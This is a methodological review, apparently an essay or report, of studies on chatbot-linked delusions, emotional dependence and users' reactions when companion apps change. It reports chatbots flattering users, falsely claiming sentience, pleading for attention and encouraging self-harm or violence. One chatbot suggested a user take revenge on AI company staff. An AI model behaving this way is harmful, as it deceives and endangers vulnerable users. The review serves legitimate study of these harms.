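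Compulsive use is the measure closest to emotional dependence. The researchers defined it as poor control over use, combined with putting the chatbot before other activities or continuing despite recognised harm. First-hand accounts described compulsive use almost five times as often as second-hand ones, but intensive use only half as often. Intensive use meant using the chatbot for most of the day or in repeated very long sessions. This difference makes sense, because a wife can see that her husband has been typing all night but may not know that he has tried to stop. The gap between first-hand and second-hand accounts in lost sleep amounts to only a few reports and could easily be due to chance.

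Second-hand accounts described delusions more often, probably partly because people experiencing a delusion don't recognise it as one. Morrin and colleagues also suggest that relatives may report the more severe cases. The large gap in reported isolation may be partly due to the form for relatives, which included a direct question about whether the person had isolated themselves and then listed isolation again among the harms to tick.

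At least 147 of the 185 reports did not clearly describe either recovery or continuing symptoms, so the 4.3% figure for recovery is not the share of people who recovered. The figure could also be biased in either direction, because people who have recovered are better able to write about what happened, while worried relatives may write during the crisis. The clinicians' initial ratings of recovery agreed poorly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.52 for delusions and 0.80 for lost sleep.

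More than half of the people who wrote about themselves mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis. The study's overall figure of 32.4% is too low because the form for relatives did not ask about diagnoses. Earlier illness is a possible confounder in many of the cases.

The evidence on crisis mishandling is thin. Twenty-one reports described a chatbot encouraging harm, all but one of them first-hand. Four people reported the suicide of a relative or someone else close to them. The researchers could not verify diagnoses and relied on people's descriptions of what the chatbot had written. Two of the researchers have received OpenAI funding for other research, and another runs the support group, so the team has ties to both sides of the dispute.

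### How cases come to light

Press and clinical cases can't establish how common these harms are. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, and nobody knows how many have had experiences like those in the 185 reports but never filed one. Even a full count of crises among users would be hard to interpret without knowing how often such crises happen anyway.

Press coverage also affects which cases become public. In Belgium, the widow's father contacted an AI expert who had spoken about ChatGPT on television, and she put the family in touch with La Libre. Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions* describes how Journal reporter Julie Jargon profiled Jacob Irwin in July 2025 and later received a tip about Stein-Erik Soelberg. Her coverage of Soelberg then prompted the tip that led to Gavalas. A newspaper known for stories about chatbots and delusions will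 receive more tips about them, so three such stories from one reporter are weak evidence that the problem is spreading.

The Human Line Project's form opened in August 2025, a few weeks after the Irwin profile. Most of the 86 reports that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September that year. Morrin and colleagues note that the overly flattering GPT-4o update and ChatGPT's memory across conversations both arrived in April. Those changes could have caused a real increase, but so could growing use of chatbots. People may also have been more willing to report a recent harm that resembled what they had just seen in the news.

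News coverage can change how people understand their own experience. Michigan Public (2026) describes James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot. While reading the Times article about Brooks, he realised that the same thing had happened to him. The article probably helped him, and without it his case might have stayed hidden. But people who first recognise their experience in a news article may later remember it in the article's terms, which makes their accounts less independent of earlier ones.

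Later summaries can also make a case sound more certain than the original reporting did. OECD's *Meta's AI Chatbots Expose Users to Harm, Reuters Wins Pulitzer for Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states that Meta's chatbots "caused direct harm". Horwitz described the messages, the confusion and the fall, and left readers to judge the cause. A researcher who counted such entries as confirmed harms would be relying on a judgement the reporter had not made.

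Other cases never reach a reporter or a doctor. Brooks spoke of his shame and embarrassment, and such feelings must keep some people silent. Gavalas's father learned how much his son had used Gemini only when he searched his son's computer about two weeks after the death. A family that cannot unlock a relative's devices may never learn that the relative used a chatbot.

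## Complete chat logs analysed by researchers

Researchers can apply the same definitions to many logs and count how often each behaviour occurs, whereas a reporter or doctor usually reads one person's log and decides what stands out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Other teams have analysed chats donated by companion app users who were not selected because of harm.

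### The 19 participants

The team, based mainly at Stanford University, ran a survey from September 2025 to January 2026 that invited volunteers to describe their experience and upload their chats. More logs came through the Human Line Project, the support group behind the 185 reports that Morrin and colleagues studied, so the two studies may include some of the same people. Journalists also referred participants whose stories they had already investigated.

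The researchers left out logs in other languages, logs their software could not easily read, and logs that showed no sign of delusions. All 19 users showed delusional thinking because the researchers had selected for it. About half of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and about half involved beliefs that the AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

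Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT at issue in the family lawsuits. The few participants who gave their age were all 30 or older, so the study provides little evidence about teenagers.

Some of the logs are more complete than others. Fourteen participants supplied between 50 and 984 conversations each, but the other five supplied only one each. Two people account for almost half of the messages. When a user edits a message or asks for a new reply, ChatGPT keeps each version of the conversation, but the team analysed only one. If a user rejected a safe reply and asked for another, the safe one could be missing from the analysis.

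The team had no medical records or formal diagnoses, but there is some evidence from outside the chats. Journalists had corroborated the events in some logs. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people about such experiences, and Moore and colleagues report that many of their participants gave interviews that matched their logs. This evidence supports the participants' accounts of what happened, but not any particular explanation of why. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) states that the spirals "led to ruined relationships and careers", which is more than the study can show.

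### How software labelled the messages

The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 labels and reduced them to 28. The labels cover sycophancy, affection, delusional content, mental health and harm. A Google language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read each message and the three before it, and rated how well each label fitted on a scale from 0 to 10. The team usually counted a score of seven or more as a match, but required nine for the labels about self-harm and violence.

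To check the software, the team took ten messages it had flagged and ten random ones for each label, 560 in all. Three people judged each message without seeing the software's answer. The software's answers matched the majority's 77.9% of the time, for an agreement score of 0.57 after correcting for chance. The people's score among themselves was 0.61, so the task was hard for them too.

The random messages are the better guide to whether the study's counts are too high. The software found a match in 49 of those 280 messages, while a majority of the human readers found one in only 25. On average, the software's counts may therefore be about twice what careful readers would have found.

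The error varies greatly between labels. People agreed with 13 of 14 flags for a chatbot claiming sentience and 11 of 12 for a chatbot expressing romantic interest, but only 4 of 13 for a chatbot attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas. The paper's figure for that last label, 37.5% of chatbot messages, is therefore probably far too high.

### Affection, sentience and isolation

The chatbot expressed romantic interest in an average of 9.1% of its messages to each participant. Across all the logs combined, the share was roughly a fifth, because some of the people with the largest logs had very romantic conversations. The chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient in an average of 21.2% of its messages to each participant. The labels for romantic interest and sentience did best in the human check, so these results are among the most reliable in the study.

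The paper gives two figures for participants who expressed romantic interest themselves, 19 of 19 and 15 of 19. In its results table, 15 people had at least five such messages, so the higher figure presumably includes anyone with at least one. The team's later online summary still uses 15, which is the safer number because human reviewers rejected 3 of the 12 flags they checked for this label. Even 15 may overstate how much romance mattered, since the researchers' short case descriptions list romantic attachment as a main theme for only three participants.

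All 19 participants also had at least five messages flagged as expressing friendship or partnership with the chatbot. People who checked 12 of those flags agreed with only 5, so the total of 37,392 flagged messages is doubtful, but most participants probably did express a bond of this kind.

Participants showed signs of attachment in what they did as well as in what they wrote. Many worried that "their" chatbot would be erased and devised rituals and coded messages to carry its personality into new conversations. The heaviest user's log averages about 208 messages a day over 19 months, counting both sides. Such behaviour is consistent with emotional dependence, but none of the 28 labels records whether someone tried to stop and failed, or what they gave up for the chatbot.

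Sixteen participants each had at least five messages flagged as saying that they felt alone, misunderstood or cut off, and human reviewers agreed with nine of the ten flags they checked. This label measures loneliness rather than isolation, and the team did not report whether such messages became more common over time. Fifteen participants also had at least five messages flagged as mentioning a mental disorder they had or believed they had. Earlier illness is therefore a likely confounder, as it was in the press and clinical cases.

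### Why longer conversations are weak evidence

Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, were followed by more than twice as much conversation as other messages. Messages in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient were followed by over 50% more. The paper's conclusion states that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", but the abstract is more cautiously worded and leaves open that the affection could be a result of heavy use.

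The cautious version is right because the statistical method in effect measures whether affection occurs in long conversations. For each message, the researchers counted how many more followed in the same conversation, and they compared messages at the same relative point, such as halfway through. Suppose Carla's conversations with a chatbot lasted 20 messages when she wanted essay help and 200 when she talked to it affectionately at night. Halfway through, 10 messages would remain in an essay conversation and 100 in a night-time one. The affectionate messages would predict ten times as much further conversation, even if Carla had planned a long conversation before she or the chatbot wrote anything affectionate.

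Some people may also be both more romantic and more talkative than others. The researchers accounted for similarities among each person's messages when calculating margins of error, but they did not limit the comparison to messages from the same person. Doing so would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, though not of changes in mood, since a lonely evening could make someone both more affectionate and more inclined to keep chatting.

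A long conversation also doesn't necessarily mean that someone spends a lot of time with the chatbot. Someone who fears losing a chatbot's personality has a reason to stay in one conversation instead of opening a new one, though they could exchange the same number of messages a day either way.

Moore and colleagues also found that after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds of the chatbot expressing it within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds of it claiming or implying sentience were 3.9 times as high. Part of the increase is because romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations, but GPT-4o and the other chatbots did often join in when they could have reminded the user that they were software.

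### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

The software flagged 81 messages in which users seemed to express suicidal thoughts or a wish to harm themselves, and 133 in which they seemed to express violent thoughts about others. Two researchers read all of them and confirmed 69 of the suicidal or self-harm messages (85%) and 82 of the violent ones (62%). The study reported only the confirmed messages.

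| What the chatbot did next | After 69 suicidal messages | After 82 violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm (for suicidal messages, or referred the user elsewhere) | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The categories overlap because a chatbot can both sympathise with someone and urge them to seek help. Giving a reason to live counts as discouraging self-harm even without a referral, so fewer than 56.4% of the suicidal messages may have received a fully safe response.

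The paper's text gives 17% for encouragement of violence, but one of its figures gives 33.3%. The online summary, which cites the version published at a conference in 2026, also gives 33.3%. The 17% is probably the percentage for discouraging violence, put in the wrong place.

Both figures for encouragement are uncertain because the researchers read all the users' flagged messages but do not report reading all the flagged replies. In the sample they checked, people agreed with only three of ten flags for a chatbot facilitating self-harm, and three of ten for facilitating violence. One disputed message concerned a mystical resurrection, and two of its three readers did not think it encouraged self-harm. The software may be more accurate on replies that directly follow a disclosure, where the subject is clearer. But 9.9% of 69 is only about seven cases, few enough to check quickly by hand.

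At least one of the violent exchanges is hard to interpret innocently. A user threatened to kill staff at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and then, if he still wanted revenge, take it with her beside him.

The percentages are also shares of messages, and a few people may have written many of those messages. Only three participants had more than four suicidal messages, and only two had more than four violent ones. One person's long crisis could therefore change either column considerably. The study is good evidence that chatbots mishandled some real crises, but not of how often they do so for users in general.

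### What is missing without a comparison group

The software labelled more than 70% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic. ChatGPT also praises people and summarises their questions in conversations about recipes, so this figure alone does not show that sycophancy was unusual in these logs. To find out, researchers would need logs from similar people who used the same version of ChatGPT and were not harmed. If sycophancy were just as common in those logs, it could still be dangerous for vulnerable people, but its frequency would not help anyone predict who would be harmed.

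The participants' own earlier chats could serve as a partial comparison. Many of the logs cover one to three years, so researchers could check whether the chatbot's replies changed before the user's beliefs did. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), a related study by several of the same researchers, examined that order over a much shorter span, from one message to the next.

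Mehta and colleagues compared two statistical models of the 19 logs. In one, the chatbot only echoed the user's delusions. In the other, its delusional messages also made later delusional messages from the user more likely, and this model fitted the logs much better. Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on them was weaker and lasted longer. Still, the effect of one chatbot message halved in less than one further message from the user. The chatbot's own earlier messages had the strongest influence on it over time.

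This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it takes account of the order of messages, but the researchers acknowledge that order alone isn't enough to show influence. A user who was becoming ill might write increasingly strange messages whatever the chatbot replied, and its replies might grow stranger in response. The labelling could also add to the apparent influence. The software labelled each message using the three before it as context, so it may have been more likely to label a user's "yes, exactly" as delusional if the chatbot had just written something delusional. The researchers note that it would be unethical to settle the question with an experiment that varied the chatbot's replies.

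A follow-up study unintentionally shows how much choosing harmful chats can distort a comparison. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) picked 589 stretches of conversation from 18 of the users because they contained the behaviours of interest, then had other models write new replies at the same points. In the original chats, 86.2% of replies contained delusional material by the study's measure. When the team reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, the figure fell to 50.3%.

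The researchers had expected a fall because they had picked the worst stretches, which a rerun was unlikely to match. The reruns also lacked ChatGPT's memory of other conversations and its hidden instructions, which may account for some of the difference. A newer model, GPT-5.4, scored 15.6%, which is 71 percentage points lower than the original chats but only 35 points lower than the rerun of GPT-4o.

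The same study also tested longer conversations, in which OpenAI has admitted its safeguards can weaken. When the team added 350 more messages from the original chat before an excerpt, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a suicidal message rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The longer test could use only excerpts with that many earlier messages, so some of the rise may come from using different conversations.

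### Chats from users not chosen for harm

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Of these, 237 donated chats totalling 464,687 messages, more than in the study of 19 harmed users. Only 11.8% of those surveyed named companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 92.9% of donors had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship, so people may confide in an app they think of as entertainment.

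The 92.9% figure calls for some caution. The paper also reports that 47.8% of people with another main purpose had such a conversation. Both figures could be right only if most donors named companionship as their main purpose, which is unlikely because so few of those surveyed did.

Emotional or social support came up in 80.3% of donated sessions and romantic or intimate role play in 68.0%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from the 19 harmed users, because they count sessions instead of messages and come from an app built for role play. They show that romance with a chatbot is common among people who were not selected for having been harmed, so romantic messages in a log are not by themselves a sign that something has gone wrong.

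The survey found lower well-being among people who mainly used the app for companionship, particularly if they used it intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. Overall, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives to turn to were also more likely to name companionship as their purpose, so unhappiness may have led people to use the app for companionship.

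In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how chatbots respond when users disclose distress, ask for help with personal struggles or express important beliefs. They kept 145 of 553 donated Character.AI and Replika transcripts after removing very short ones and role play unrelated to the user's real life. They also had 386 transcripts from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks.

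Replika tended to ask questions and express care, GPT-4.1 gave advice, and Character.AI's characters had no consistent approach. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer questions, but for some kinds of distress it set more boundaries or referred more users elsewhere. Chu and colleagues are concerned about the drop in questions. The increase in referrals could be an improvement, depending on how much help those users needed.

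### Separating reliance from harm

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most detailed labels for companion relationships. The study drew on an earlier survey of 303 adult Character.AI and Replika users, 167 of whom had agreed to donate chats. After excluding transcripts that consisted entirely of storytelling and people who had sent only screenshots, the researchers had 114 transcripts from 110 people.

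Fourteen of the taxonomy's labels describe behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance, such as letting the chatbot decide whether a reaction is justified. The other 35 describe harms, including distress, loss of confidence and damage to other relationships. A harm counts only if the transcript connects it to the chatbot, so grief over a divorce would not count if the user merely mentions it. Three to five people labelled each transcript, and the team kept the labels that a majority accepted.

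| Finding | Transcripts (of 114) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one overreliance behaviour | 72 | 63.2% |
| Treating the chatbot as a genuine companion | 58 | 50.9% |
| Seeking comfort or emotional support from it | 16 | 14.0% |
| Expressing no need to talk to other people | 5 | 4.4% |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0.9% |
| At least one harm connected to the chatbot | 12 | 10.5% |

Over 60% of the behaviours recorded were sharing details of private life or treating the chatbot as a genuine companion, for example by asking a character about its life as a spy. Nguyen and colleagues state clearly that none of these behaviours is harmful in itself, so the 63.2% isn't a rate of emotional dependence. The behaviours were also concentrated in a few people's chats, with five transcripts containing 61% of the user messages labelled as overreliance.

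The donated chats are also poorly suited to detecting dependence. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories lasting about two and a half hours or less. Carla's dependence took months to develop, and most of the evidence for it, such as her dropping the climbing club, was outside the chat. Most cases like hers would not be detectable in transcripts this short.

The harms vary widely in seriousness. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and it responded by asking his name. He was heartbroken and angry that it had not listened. A woman using Character.AI or Replika was encouraged by her chatbot to see a therapist, which she could not afford, and she then told it that she hated herself and did not want to go on living as she was. The advice was sensible, and her despair may have had little to do with the chatbot. Another user felt guilty about not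 making enough time for her companion, which she also credited with keeping her alive. Her guilt fits Julian De Freitas's suggestion that people begin to look after a companion that seems to need them.

Overreliance and harm often occurred together, partly because their definitions overlap. "Emotional dependence" is one of the overreliance behaviours and "dependency" is one of the harms, so the same message can easily count as both. The study provides useful terms and some revealing cases, but it can't show that overreliance leads to harm.

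### How accurate are machine-made labels?

Nguyen and colleagues based their figures for behaviours and harms on human readings of the transcripts. They then tested whether three language models could find the 14 overreliance behaviours. For 12 behaviours, at least one combination of model and instructions met the team's standard, which balanced finding genuine cases against raising false alarms. No combination met it for the other two, expressing no need to talk to other people and returning compulsively, which are among the behaviours closest to isolation and dependence. The transcripts contained only six examples of the two combined, too few for a proper test.

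Other studies' software made different kinds of error:

| Study | What the software looked for | Share of flags that were right | Share of genuine cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues | Users' suicidal messages | 85% | Unknown |
| Moore and colleagues | Users' violent messages | 62% | Unknown |
| Mehta and colleagues | Users' delusional messages | 67% | 80% |
| Chu and colleagues | Replies that push back, set limits or refer the user elsewhere | 85–92% | 29–34% |

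Chu and colleagues' software missed about two-thirds of the replies in the last row, so an uncorrected count of how often companion chatbots challenge or refer their users would be much too low. An uncorrected count of violent messages would be too high.

A detector's flags are also less reliable when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Nguyen and colleagues tested their software on sets in which one message in five was a genuine example. On such a set, a detector that found 80% of the messages in which users seek comfort from a chatbot, and wrongly flagged 5% of all other messages, would be right in 80% of its flags. In the actual transcripts, only about 1.4% of users' messages were of this kind. Out of 10,000 user messages, the same detector would find 112 of the 140 genuine ones and wrongly flag 493 others, so about four in five of its flags would be wrong.

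Suicidal messages are rarer still. Moore and colleagues had two people read every flagged message, which removes most false alarms but can't recover messages the software never flagged. People often refer to suicide indirectly, so the 69 confirmed messages are probably an undercount, even among these 19 users.

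## User posts, interviews and reactions when a companion changes

A chat log may not show that a user is struggling to quit a companion app, for example by deleting it at night and reinstalling it the next morning. Users describe these struggles to one another on forums, mostly on Reddit, and to researchers in interviews. Their accounts are the best evidence of how dependence feels and develops, although researchers can rarely check them.

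### Feeling responsible for the chatbot

An earlier finding about Replika resembles Julian De Freitas's suggestion that people look after a companion that seems needy. In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) searched Replika's main Reddit forum for mental health terms such as "lonely", "therapist" and "suicidal", and analysed 582 posts by 500 users, written between June 2017 and April 2021. They developed their categories from the posts instead of starting with a theory.

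Some Replika users worried that their chatbot missed them, partly because it told them it was lonely when they were away. People who play a game too much don't usually have this worry. One user felt guilty about neglecting her Replika and imagined it sitting by the phone. Another told Replika about a plan to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked a forum how to cope with the guilt.

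In what Laestadius and colleagues call role-taking, a user considers what the chatbot seems to need and may put those needs first. The term comes from research on people who stay in unhappy relationships, and the researchers saw the same pattern in users who kept talking to a Replika that upset them. One user felt "extreme guilt" about having "raised" a depressed Replika but could not delete it because it was their best friend. A company could stop its chatbot from pleading for attention, so this behaviour is a more specific possible cause of harm than companionship in general.

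Several suicidal users posted that Replika had helped them, and one called it a "lifeline". Others shared screenshots of it encouraging suicide or self-harm. The researchers found negative experiences in 218 posts and positive ones in 144, but their search terms favoured people with mental health problems, so the ratio is weak evidence about typical users. Lonely users generally said they had been lonely before they tried Replika. Most posts describe a single moment, so they can't show whether these users became lonelier afterwards.

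### How dependence develops

Many users did not set out to find a companion. For *My Boyfriend is AI*, Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) studied the 1,506 top-ranked posts from a Reddit forum of that name, which had over 27,000 members. In 10.2% of the posts, users described a relationship that began unintentionally, often while they were using a chatbot for work, and in only 6.5% did they describe looking for a relationship. ChatGPT was the partner in 36.7% of posts and Replika in 1.6%, though Replika users have their own forums.

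Users reported less loneliness in 12.2% of the posts and better mental health in 6.2%. One person with borderline personality disorder found conversation with people exhausting and wrote that talking to a chatbot left them more energy for human friends. Users acknowledged being emotionally dependent in 9.5% of the posts and avoiding real relationships in 4.3%.

The percentages are rough because a language model sorted these posts, and a second model agreed with it only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on measures where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also states that 71% of posts report no negative effects, but these posts probably just don't mention any. Someone sharing a picture of themselves with their AI boyfriend has no particular reason to mention that the relationship is affecting their sleep.

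*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, September 2026) is a much larger study of teenagers. The researchers used keywords to search 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for those about attachment, distress or overuse. A language model then picked out the posts that seemed to come from 13- to 17-year-olds and extracted relevant quotations. The researchers grouped the resulting 17,053 quotations, from 3,930 posts, into 53 topics.

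Teenagers described turning to a chatbot when parents were unavailable or they would have had to wait to see a professional. Some used it to practise. One gained the confidence to tell a crush about their feelings, and another tried out different pronouns. Others gave up sleep, schoolwork and time with people. One had a panic attack on waking to find the site down.

These posts also show the guilt that Laestadius and colleagues had found among Replika users. One teenager knew the chatbot was not real but still felt bad about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt it. Manoli and colleagues likewise found that heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika could be deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. Reminding users that a character is artificial may therefore do little to prevent dependence.

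Namvarpour and colleagues attribute users' sense of a two-way relationship to the way the chatbot responds to what they have just written, seems to share a past with them, and seems to have feelings of its own. This explanation fits the posts, but the researchers did not test whether removing any of these features would weaken the attachment.

Interviews give more detail than short posts. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), Yuan, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 18 adults who used Replika, Character.AI or similar apps. One no longer saw the need for friends because "Replika is enough for me". She had tried to put human connection first but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting. Another used a character to rehearse a conversation with a friend and found it helped. Xie and Pentina interviewed 14 Replika users and also linked attachment to distress and a lack of company. Both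 teams interviewed current users, so they did not hear from people who had tried a companion and lost interest.

The difficulty of stopping is clearest on forums for people who want to quit. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, r/ChatbotAddiction and r/AIDangers. They classed 176 as mainly about addiction, dependence or chatbots replacing people, and another 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support. They report these as 14.9% and 12.9% of posts, which implies a total of about 1,185, roughly half the number they collected. Even with a consistent total, the percentages would be a poor measure of how common these problems are among companion users, because many people on r/AIDangers are worried about AI escaping human control and may not have a companion.

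*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), an earlier study of Character.AI users, found that teenagers most often wanted to cut down because they had gradually realised how much the app was harming their lives. It also describes teenagers who moved away from the app after they began socialising more. For them, a lack of company may have kept the habit going.

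### Who writes the posts

| Study | Posts analysed | Whose posts were likely to be included |
|---|---|---|
| Laestadius and colleagues | 582 | Replika users who mentioned mental health |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | 1,506 | People whose posts were popular on a forum for AI relationships |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,428 collected | People worried about AI or trying to quit chatbots |
| Namvarpour and colleagues | 3,930 | Apparent teenagers who described attachment, distress or overuse |

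Companion chatbot relationships look very different from one forum to another. On the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, 25.4% of posts described a clear net benefit and 3.0% a net harm. Its moderators aim for a supportive community and ban debate about whether AI is conscious, and its top-ranked posts are usually ones that members liked. People join r/ChatbotAddiction, by contrast, because something has gone wrong. Averaging the two forums would not give an estimate for ordinary users, many of whom never post about their chatbot.

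The posters' ages are also uncertain. Namvarpour and colleagues used a language model to identify teenagers' posts from clues such as mentions of exams, teachers and parents. In a check of 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of the posts it labelled as teenage, and it found 74% of the teenage posts. However, the researchers had no proof of anyone's age, and a 19-year-old who posts about her exams and her mother could easily pass for 16. The researchers also told the model to favour quotations about dependence and distress, so the number of posts on each topic does not measure how common the problem is.

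Nobody can confirm that the panic attack happened, or that the user with the crush exists. People may exaggerate for an audience, and on a forum about addiction they pick up words like "relapse" to describe a bad week. Still, Replika users before 2021 and apparent teenagers on newer apps describe similar guilt. They are unlikely to have all invented it, so the posts are good evidence that some people have this experience.

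### When a company changes the companion

A sudden change to a companion chatbot is an unplanned test of users' attachment to it. The company chooses the date, so the timing doesn't depend on what is happening in a particular user's life. Researchers can see how people react, but usually only those who post about it.

In late 2020 Luka, the company that makes Replika, moved some free features into a paid subscription. Users who couldn't afford it wrote that they had lost a friend or partner, and Laestadius and colleagues found that some mentioned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. In early 2023 Luka removed erotic role-play. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) summarises a case study by Raffaele Ciriello and colleagues in which users treated the removal as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. That account does not include how many users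 reacted this way.

Vidler and Middleweek (2026), in *Companion AI and Ethical Design*, argue that even ordinary faults reveal attachment, because users explain what they miss when something breaks. They examined 14,081 posts and comments about Replika from before 2021 and found intimate language, such as "I love" or "trust", in half of them. But intimate language was one of the criteria for including a post or comment, and the words "bug", "error" and "broken" appear fewer than 1,700 times in total, so the finding that half used it can't show that half of all fault reports expressed intimacy.

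Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for under-18s took effect on 25 November 2025, according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026). It could have been the most informative of these changes, because researchers could have compared the sleep, mood and time with friends of 17-year-olds, who were affected, and 18-year-olds, who were not, before and after. The forum studies contain only individual reactions to age restrictions, and some of these reactions may be to earlier restrictions. Some apparent teenagers in Namvarpour and colleagues' study supported limits on sexual content but objected to losing everything else. One wrote that the app had helped them manage their mental health and that they could no longer use it because they were a minor.

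Such a comparison would still have been flawed, because the teenagers most attached to the app had the strongest reason to get around the ban with a false birth date. Restrictions can also help people leave. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* describes one Character.AI user who quit the app before the ban because new filters had started blocking even hugs. If the company's bankruptcy led it to close, adults would lose their companions too.

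The best-documented reaction came when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. In August 2025 the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then brought it back as an option within days. OpenAI announced that developers would lose access to GPT-4o in February 2026, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

Lai collected 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August. Two researchers read them all. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks, and 6% did both. Nearly 59% fitted none of the study's ten categories. Only 381 accounts wrote the posts, so a few frequent posters could have affected the percentages. Searching by hashtag also selected people who wanted GPT-4o back and excluded anyone who was content with GPT-5 or hadn't noticed the change.

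Even among these protesters, many complaints were about something other than losing a companion, so treating the whole backlash as grief would overstate how much attachment there was. Posts that mentioned losing a choice used the language of rights about twice as often as the rest (27.7% compared with 14.9%), but were not clearly more likely to express grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers a larger set of 57,419 posts about the campaign, in which the most common theme (15.3%) was OpenAI's response and whether users could trust it. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) includes a Reddit user who had valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction and complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story.

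Some users, though, were strongly attached to their companions. One user in Lai's study had named a companion Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) had cried all morning. Lai found few stories of people moving their companion elsewhere and suggests that users saw the companion as inseparable from GPT-4o. On the forum that Pataranutaporn and colleagues studied, however, members exchanged advice on saving old conversations and recreating a companion's personality with written instructions. People who managed this had less reason to join a protest, which may be why Lai found so few of them.

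### Grief and harm

Grief shows that the companion mattered to the user, but not that it was bad for them. People also grieve when a dog dies or a good therapist moves away.

Suppose Carla's app had closed in January. She might have cried for a week and then gone back to the climbing club, which would suggest the app had been displacing other people. Or she might have lost her only company in a new city and become more isolated. Her post on the first night could read the same in both cases. Researchers would need to follow her for several months to tell which had happened, and none of these studies of product changes followed users that long.

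One member of the "My Boyfriend is AI" forum had applied for 13-hour shifts to pay for access to a companion on GPT-4o. This is stronger evidence of emotional dependence than grief is, because it shows what the user was prepared to give up.

Losing a companion chatbot can itself be harmful. If the posts about self-harm after Replika's 2020 change are true, they suggest that Luka's decision hurt some vulnerable people. The decision could have hurt them even if Replika had been good for them until then. A company that ends a risky product therefore has reason to give users notice and direct them to other support.

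### Before and after a first Replika post

Yuan and colleagues also tried to measure whether Replika changes people's mental health, using Reddit posts. They identified 3,451 people who had used phrases such as "my Replika" on Replika's main forum between January 2023 and February 2025. They took each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the start date and collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

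The researchers used three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude; people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa; and people who posted about films or cute animals and had not discussed AI assistants. The last group had no natural start date, so the researchers assigned one to each person.

They then used propensity score matching. A statistical model estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika poster, based on how often they posted, the words they used and how often they had already expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers compared people with similar scores and dropped those without a good match, leaving 1,984 Replika posters. Matching made the groups more alike. The largest remaining difference was 0.23 standard deviations, just within the team's limit of 0.25 but above the 0.1 limit many researchers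 prefer.

Finally, they compared the change in each group. If posts expressing loneliness rose from 2% to 3% among Replika posters and from 2% to 2.4% in a comparison group, the extra rise would be 0.6 percentage points. This method removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as one group always having been lonelier.

| Language in posts | Extra rise compared with AI chatbot forums | Compared with voice assistant forums | Compared with other Reddit users |
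|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Anxiety | 0.68 | 0.28 (could be chance) | 0.54 |

These figures appear to be percentage points, so the extra rise in suicidal language would be about 6 to 14 posts per 1,000. The paper also gives relative differences of 28% to 52% for suicidal thoughts and 63% to 106% for loneliness. These sound much more alarming because a small increase in something rare can be a large percentage.

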